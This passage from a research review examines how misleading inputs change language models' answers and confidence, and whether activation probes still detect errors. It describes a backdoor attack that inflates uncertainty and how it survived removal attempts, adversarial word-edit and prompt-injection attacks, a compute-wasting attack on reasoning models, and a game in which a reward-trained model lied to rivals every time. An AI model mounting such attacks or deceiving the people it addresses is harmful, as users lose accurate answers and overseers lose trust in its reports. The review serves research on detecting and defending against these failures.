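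The attack succeeded on 97 to 100% of test questions in four models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, though any rise in uncertainty, however small, counted as success. For Mistral 7B, the rate fell to 76.8% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and to 57.2% on medical questions. Zeng and colleagues also tried to remove the backdoor from Mistral. Further training on clean data left the success rate at 100%, deleting suspicious words from the prompt reduced it to 98%, and removing a fifth of the model's parameters reduced it to 76.8%.

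Two later attacks also increased uncertainty. In *Injecting Falsehoods* (2025), an attacker alters the prompt on its way to the model. This lowered accuracy, and one version of the attack consistently produced the highest uncertainty in the answers. *Chatter Attack* (2026) targets reasoning models, which normally become more certain as they approach a final answer. It aims to waste computing power by searching for text that keeps the entropy of each token high, so that the model continues to express doubt. It therefore provides little evidence about wrong answers.

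Lowering one kind of confidence may leave another unchanged. Obadinma and Zhu compared stated confidence with answer probability in Llama 3 8B when it answered immediately. On StrategyQA, the word-editing search cut average stated confidence from 43.4 to 22.3, but average answer probability went from 92.3% to 92.8%. The starting average of 43.4 is strangely low for this model. The model may sometimes have rated whether the statement was true instead of whether its answer was right, which would make a change from "true" to "false" look like a large drop in confidence. On TruthfulQA, both measures fell slightly, stated confidence from 87.1 to 83.1 and answer probability from 94.0% to 92.7%.

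### How confident the wrong answers were

The clearest evidence of confident errors comes from attacks that ignored confidence. Obadinma and Zhu tested film reviews that earlier researchers had altered to make models misjudge them. When GPT-3.5 answered immediately, its accuracy fell from 100% to 86.3%, but its average stated confidence fell only from 92.7 to 90.4. If the correct answers kept their original confidence, the average for the wrong ones was about

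$$c_{\text{wrong}} = c_0 - \frac{d}{w} = 92.7 - \frac{2.3}{0.137} \approx 76$$

where $c_0$ is the original average, $d$ is the overall fall and $w$ is the share of answers that were wrong. The same calculation gives 56 to 68 for the other three ways of asking. If the correct answers also lost confidence, these figures would be higher. The new errors were therefore less confident than the original answers, but the model still rated them above 50.

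Even when a search was meant to lower a model's confidence, it sometimes made the model answer wrongly without lowering its confidence. When the search added typos to TruthfulQA questions, Llama 3 8B changed 73% of its correct answers, or about 92 of 126. Its stated confidence fell on only 51 of the 200 questions, so at least 41 correct answers changed without any recorded fall in confidence. For GPT-3.5 on MedMCQA, the same calculation gives at least 37 of about 119. Both models were answering immediately.

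Other wrong answers did come with lower confidence. Obadinma and Zhu found that confidence changed most on questions where the answer changed. Their word-editing searches stopped once the answer changed, so the results don't show whether further edits would have made the model more confident in its new answer.

Formento and colleagues continued past that point in a worked example, a favourable film review that Llama 3 8B had correctly labelled positive. The score for "negative" started at 0.13 and rose to 0.33 after one word swap. The second raised it to 0.78 and flipped the label, so a single edit can take a model from a right answer to a fairly confident wrong one. After five swaps, the score was 0.97. The first swap removed "refreshingly", which carried much of the praise, so part of the early change may be reasonable. But two later swaps introduced "awesome" and "fun", and the score still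 rose. The researchers saw similar behaviour in several other examples but don't report an average.

Neither study ran a search for higher confidence. Obadinma and Zhu note that such attacks are possible but could raise confidence only a little, because the models' stated confidence is already high. Even without a search, average stated confidence rose in seven of eight combinations of model and way of asking when the researchers added a claim of 100% confidence to the user's question. The largest rise was for GPT-3.5 with rated steps, by 28.3 points to 97.4. The added sentence also changed 16.3% of its correct answers in that test, but the published averages don't show how confident the model was in the resulting errors.

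## What probes detect when the input misleads

When a misleading input changes a model's answer without lowering its confidence, the output shows no sign of the error. The activations still might, because they contain information that the output doesn't. Researchers look for these signs with correctness probes, which predict from the activations whether an answer is right. They have tested these probes much less often on prompts altered to mislead than on ordinary questions.

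### Training a correctness probe

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained such probes on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They had each model answer a set of questions, marked the answers right or wrong, and discarded refusals. They then trained a linear classifier to predict whether an answer was right from the residual stream at one token and one layer, choosing the layer that worked best on separate validation questions. Gao and colleagues used a similar method on neuron activity in their search for H-Neurons.

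The choice of token also affects how well a probe works. The probes worked best on the exact answer tokens, the ones that would change whether the answer is correct if they were altered. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", those are the tokens of "Hartford". At the end of the question, the model has not answered yet, so a probe can only estimate how likely it is to answer correctly. The last token of a long reply may come well after the answer.

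A fair baseline should read the same tokens as the probe. These are the AUROCs for the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on trivia and mathematics:

| Signal | Mistral, trivia | Mistral, maths | Llama, trivia | Llama, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean logit, whole reply | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Lowest logit, answer tokens | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Probe, end of question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
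| Probe, answer tokens | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

On trivia, the best probe for Llama beat the mean logit by 17 points, but it beat the lowest logit among the answer tokens by only 4. Most of its apparent advantage came from being applied at the answer tokens.

### Transfer and repeated errors

Orgad and colleagues also tested each probe on nine datasets it was not trained on. Most scores were above 0.5, but this is weak evidence of a general signal of truth. Each score was the larger of the probe's AUROC and one minus its AUROC, so even a useless probe would usually score slightly above 0.5. The transferred probes also rarely beat a baseline that used the lowest logit among the answer tokens. When they did, the two datasets mostly needed similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions.

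To sort the errors by type, they sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. Probes recognised questions that drew more than ten different answers with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90. They were much worse (0.59 to 0.67) at recognising questions that drew the same wrong answer at least half the time, the study's closest equivalent to confident errors. Each probe had to separate one type from everything else, so these scores don't directly measure error detection. They are consistent with the finding by Cheang and colleagues that errors based on a strong association produce activations much like those for facts. Simhi and colleagues tried training aimed at confident errors, but it helped only a little.

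The most encouraging result came from using a probe to choose among the model's 30 answers to each question. This improved accuracy on all three tasks, in some groups of questions by 30 to 40 percentage points. Those groups included questions on which the model usually gave the same wrong answer but gave the right one at least once. A majority vote is bound to fail on these questions, so a random choice is a fairer comparison. Still, the probe often picked an answer that the model seldom gave. Question difficulty can't explain that choice, because all 30 answers were to the same question.

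### Two newer detectors

Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, used the activations at the first token of an answer to predict whether the answer was correct, with about 75% accuracy across six models. A classifier can score well by always guessing the more common outcome, so that accuracy should be compared with a baseline. For Llama 3 8B on trivia, always guessing "correct" was right 69.9% of the time, and predictions from the best layer's activations were right 75.9% of the time. Asking the model to rate its own answer did better, at 78.9%. For the two older Llama 2 models, the activations predicted correctness clearly better than the models' self-ratings did.

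On trivia, the researchers got higher AUROCs from a different set of features, which they computed by applying the logit lens at every layer. The most important were the entropy of the final prediction and the probability of the chosen token. A classifier that relies on these two features partly measures ordinary confidence, so we should expect it to miss wrong answers with low entropy. Features from earlier layers alone did better than those from the final layer alone, so the earlier layers may carry some signal that the output doesn't show.

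Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, looked for a small set of sparse autoencoder features that promote wrong answers in Gemma 2 9B, much as the search for H-Neurons looked for a few neurons. They scored each feature $i$ by how much it favoured the wrong token over the right one:

$$C_i = s_i \, d_i \cdot (u_{\text{wrong}} - u_{\text{right}})$$

Here $s_i$ is the feature's activity, $d_i$ is the direction it writes, and each $u$ is the direction that raises one token's logit. If a feature has an activity of 2, and each unit of activity raises the wrong token's logit by 0.3 and lowers the right one's by 0.1, its score is 2 × (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.8. One high-scoring feature was active when the model wrongly gave the year as 1993, and another was active when it confused pairs such as Tesla and Edison.

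A probe on the top 100 features had an AUROC of 0.93 on new questions from its own dataset, compared with 0.84 for the best earlier method. On TriviaQA, which it had not trained on, most of the advantage disappeared (0.80 against 0.79). The researchers call the features causal, but they inferred this from the features' direct effect on the logits and didn't test it by switching the features off. They also didn't test prompts designed to mislead.

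### Altered wording

Rewording a statement can make a probe fail even if the meaning stays the same. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, added typos, changed the word order, negated statements or translated them into French and Spanish. They measured how unfamiliar the result was to each model by its perplexity:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

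where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the $i$-th of $N$ tokens. If every token has a probability of 0.25, the perplexity is 4, and at 0.05 it is 20.

For Llama 3.1 8B, probes separated simple true and false statements with an AUROC of at least 0.96 in the original wording. The scores fell as the altered statements' perplexity rose, as they did with other models and datasets. They also fell on questions the model answered correctly. The researchers retrained the probes on each altered version, so the drop isn't just a failure to transfer from the original wording. But heavy typos and machine translation can damage a statement's meaning as well as make it less familiar, which may account for part of the drop.

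Smaller changes to the input can leave truth probes mostly unaffected. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that, on medical questions, negation and a change of text collection disrupted the probes, but a change of register, such as from technical to plain language, mostly did not. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats an older objection, based on failures on negated statements, that probes may have learned something that only correlates with truth in their training data.

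### Misleading prompts and documents

A test posted on a forum used misleading prompts with contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method from 2022 that trains a probe without labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. For the question "Are cats mammals?", the experimenters recorded the activations once with "Yes" added and once with "No". They normalised the two groups separately, so that the probe couldn't just detect which word was there. Then they trained it to give the two versions probabilities $p_+$ and $p_-$ that minimise

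$$(p_+ + p_- - 1)^2 + \min(p_+, p_-)^2$$

The first part of the loss penalises probabilities that don't add up to one, and the second prevents the probe from answering 0.5 every time. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

The experimenters trained the probes on ordinary prompts and then altered the prompts. The largest contrast came from UnifiedQA, an older question-answering model. When the experimenters put "What is the incorrect answer?" before the question, the model's accuracy fell from 85% to 27%, while the probe's fell from 81% to 80%. This is good evidence that the activations can still separate right answers from wrong ones when the output is wrong. But a model that gives a wrong answer on request is following instructions, which isn't the same as being misled.

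A more relevant prompt stated that one of the choices was a particular wrong answer. With this prompt, UnifiedQA's own accuracy was at most 55%, while the probe's was at least 67%. For another model, DeBERTa, the same prompt reduced the accuracy of every method, including probes trained with labels, to below 31%. The probe's resistance to the prompt therefore depended on the model. The test didn't measure how confident the models were in their wrong answers.

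Liu and colleagues tested a situation closer to everyday use by giving models a document with each trivia question. To make the incorrect documents, they replaced every mention of the answer in the correct document with something false. The irrelevant documents came from other questions.

| Document | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 74.9% | 55.8% |
| Correct | 88.8% | 90.6% | 85.6% |
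| Irrelevant | 57.9% | 72.7% | 48.8% |
| Incorrect | 35.8% | 40.6% | 33.2% |

They then used the activations to compute a score that rises when the answer draws on the document and falls when the MLP layers contribute more, as they might when the model draws on stored knowledge. Averaged over four models, the score was higher with the correct document than with the incorrect one for 79.2% of questions. Stated confidence was higher with the correct document for only about 20% of questions. This figure can fall below chance because ties count as failures, and models that nearly always state the same high number will produce many ties.

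The score would be hard to use as a warning, because it compares two versions of a document and a user normally has only one. It also measures reliance on the document rather than truth, so a falsehood that the model fully accepts could score as high as a fact. The researchers tested their correctness classifier only without documents, so it is unknown whether the classifier would have caught the errors that false documents caused.

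### When two labels agree

A probe can also fail because its training examples don't separate the property it should detect from another one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) showed this with a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. With allies, the true value and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those cases could be detecting either.

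After reward training, Gemma 2 9B lied to rivals every time. A "truth" probe trained on the ally cases then had an AUROC of 0.006 on the rival cases. That score is almost perfectly backwards, as we would expect if the probe was detecting the required answer. A probe trained on both kinds of case scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the true value was still available. (The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, and the bit was in the prompt, so the model didn't have to recall anything.)

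Retraining a probe for each new prompt can also create false differences. With one set of instructions for Llama 3.1 8B, a retrained probe scored 0.080 on the rival cases and an unchanged probe scored 0.986, although both scored perfectly on the ally cases.

Correctness probes trained on ordinary questions have a similar weakness. In those questions, the right answer is usually also the familiar one and the one the model prefers. With a misleading input, these properties no longer belong to the same answer, and the probe has often not been trained on such cases.

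### Readable answerability, unchanged behaviour

Even a reliable signal helps only if it affects what the model does. In an experiment posted on a forum in 2026, a probe in the middle of Llama 3.1 8B separated answerable from unanswerable questions with 97.4% accuracy, counting both kinds equally. The model itself abstained on only about a quarter of the unanswerable ones:

| Questions | Answered | Abstained | Share abstained |
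|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 1,696 | 641 | 27.4% |
| Unanswerable | 780 | 252 | 24.4% |

The experimenter concludes that the model represents answerability but doesn't act on it. The mismatch is even larger in the first row, where the model abstained slightly more often on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones. Among the unanswerable questions, those it answered also scored as more unanswerable, on average, than those it abstained on, along the direction that separated answerable from unanswerable questions. We would expect the opposite if abstention depended on this signal.

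Part of this may have less striking explanations. The answerable questions came from trivia collections, and the model may have declined some because it didn't know the fact. The unanswerable ones included subjective and hypothetical questions, which a thoughtful discussion can reasonably address. The two groups also came from different sources, so they may be distinguishable by their wording, as they partly were in Wagner's test. The forum experiment had no reported check for this.

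Other models show the same mismatch. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that probes on reasoning models' activations could detect whether a question was answerable while the models were working on it, but that the models made too little use of this information in their final answers.

### Steering towards abstention

If the signal is present but has too little effect, a researcher can try to strengthen it. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) found a direction that detected unanswerable questions across datasets better than earlier methods, and steering along it made models abstain. But steering that made a model abstain on every question would also produce that result, so it is important to measure how many correct answers are lost.

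Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured this cost on 4,000 PopQA questions. They collected one greedy answer and five samples for each question. Among questions with no correct answer in the six, they called an error confident if at least four samples repeated the wrong greedy answer, and uncertain if at most two did. Then they steered each model towards "unknown", using the average difference in activations between questions with no correct answer and questions with at least one. The table shows how much abstention rose, in percentage points:

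| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors | 44 | 30 | 18 |
| Uncertain errors, random direction | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| Confident errors | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Correct answers | 7 | 3 | 1 |

So steering affected some answers more than others. In Gemma, it turned roughly 70 errors into abstentions and lost 5 of 644 correct answers. But most of those errors were uncertain, and about 98% of the confident errors remained. In Llama, steering removed a larger share of the correct answers than of the confident errors.

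The training labels may explain this. The model already abstained on most questions with no correct answer (68 to 92%, depending on the model), so the direction mainly separates questions the model would decline from those it gets right. Adding the direction strengthens an existing tendency to decline, which may be weak when the model is about to make a confident error. It also did little to help the model recall facts. Of the errors where a right answer had appeared among the samples, only 3 to 11% became correct, about as many as when a random direction was added.

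Sadeghi and Becker also tried steering only the questions that a probe had flagged. For the same loss of correct answers, all three models abstained on more of their uncertain errors, with a clear gain in Qwen (25 points against 12) and small gains in the others. Entropy at the first token was sometimes as useful as the probe for deciding which questions to steer, and it was at least as good at separating uncertain errors from confident ones.

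A failed attempt at steering doesn't prove that a model ignores what a probe detects, because the best directions for the two jobs differ. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions of the form

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the two groups' average activations, $\Sigma$ describes how much activations vary within each group, $I$ is the identity matrix, and a larger $\lambda$ makes that variation matter less. Suppose the groups differ by 1 in each of two coordinates, with variances of 4 and 0.25. With $\lambda = 0$, the weights are 0.25 and 4, so the probe depends much less on the noisier first coordinate. Steering along those weights barely changes that coordinate, even though the groups differ equally in both. In tests on truthfulness, the best probe direction shifted the models' preference for true answers only 21 to 64%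 as much as $\Delta\mu$ did.

### Truth, familiarity or difficulty

A probe that predicts correctness on ordinary questions may be detecting whether the answer is true, how strongly the answer is associated with the words of the question (familiarity), or how often the model gets questions of this kind right (difficulty). Jayabahu's game raises a fourth possibility, that the probe detects whichever answer the model is about to give.

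These explanations make different predictions when the familiar answer is wrong. Suppose a model knows that Barack Obama was born in Honolulu, but switches to Chicago after a misleading passage. An experimenter could write each city into each prompt as the answer, then read an unchanged probe at the city's tokens:

| The probe detects | Plain question | With the misleading passage |
|---|---|---|
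| Truth | Honolulu scores higher | Honolulu scores higher |
| Familiarity | Chicago scores higher | Chicago scores higher |
| Difficulty | Both score the same | Both score the same, but lower |
| The model's preferred answer | Honolulu scores higher | Chicago scores higher |

The full set would also need questions whose familiar answer is right, since otherwise a probe could pass by favouring unfamiliar answers. To test confident errors, the experimenter would keep only cases where the misled model gave its wrong answer with high probability and repeated it across samples. No known study has combined these conditions. If the probe failed, a second probe trained on both plain and misleading prompts would help explain why. If the second probe succeeded on new misleading prompts where the first failed, the activations would still separate right from wrong answers, and the first probe's training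 would be the problem.
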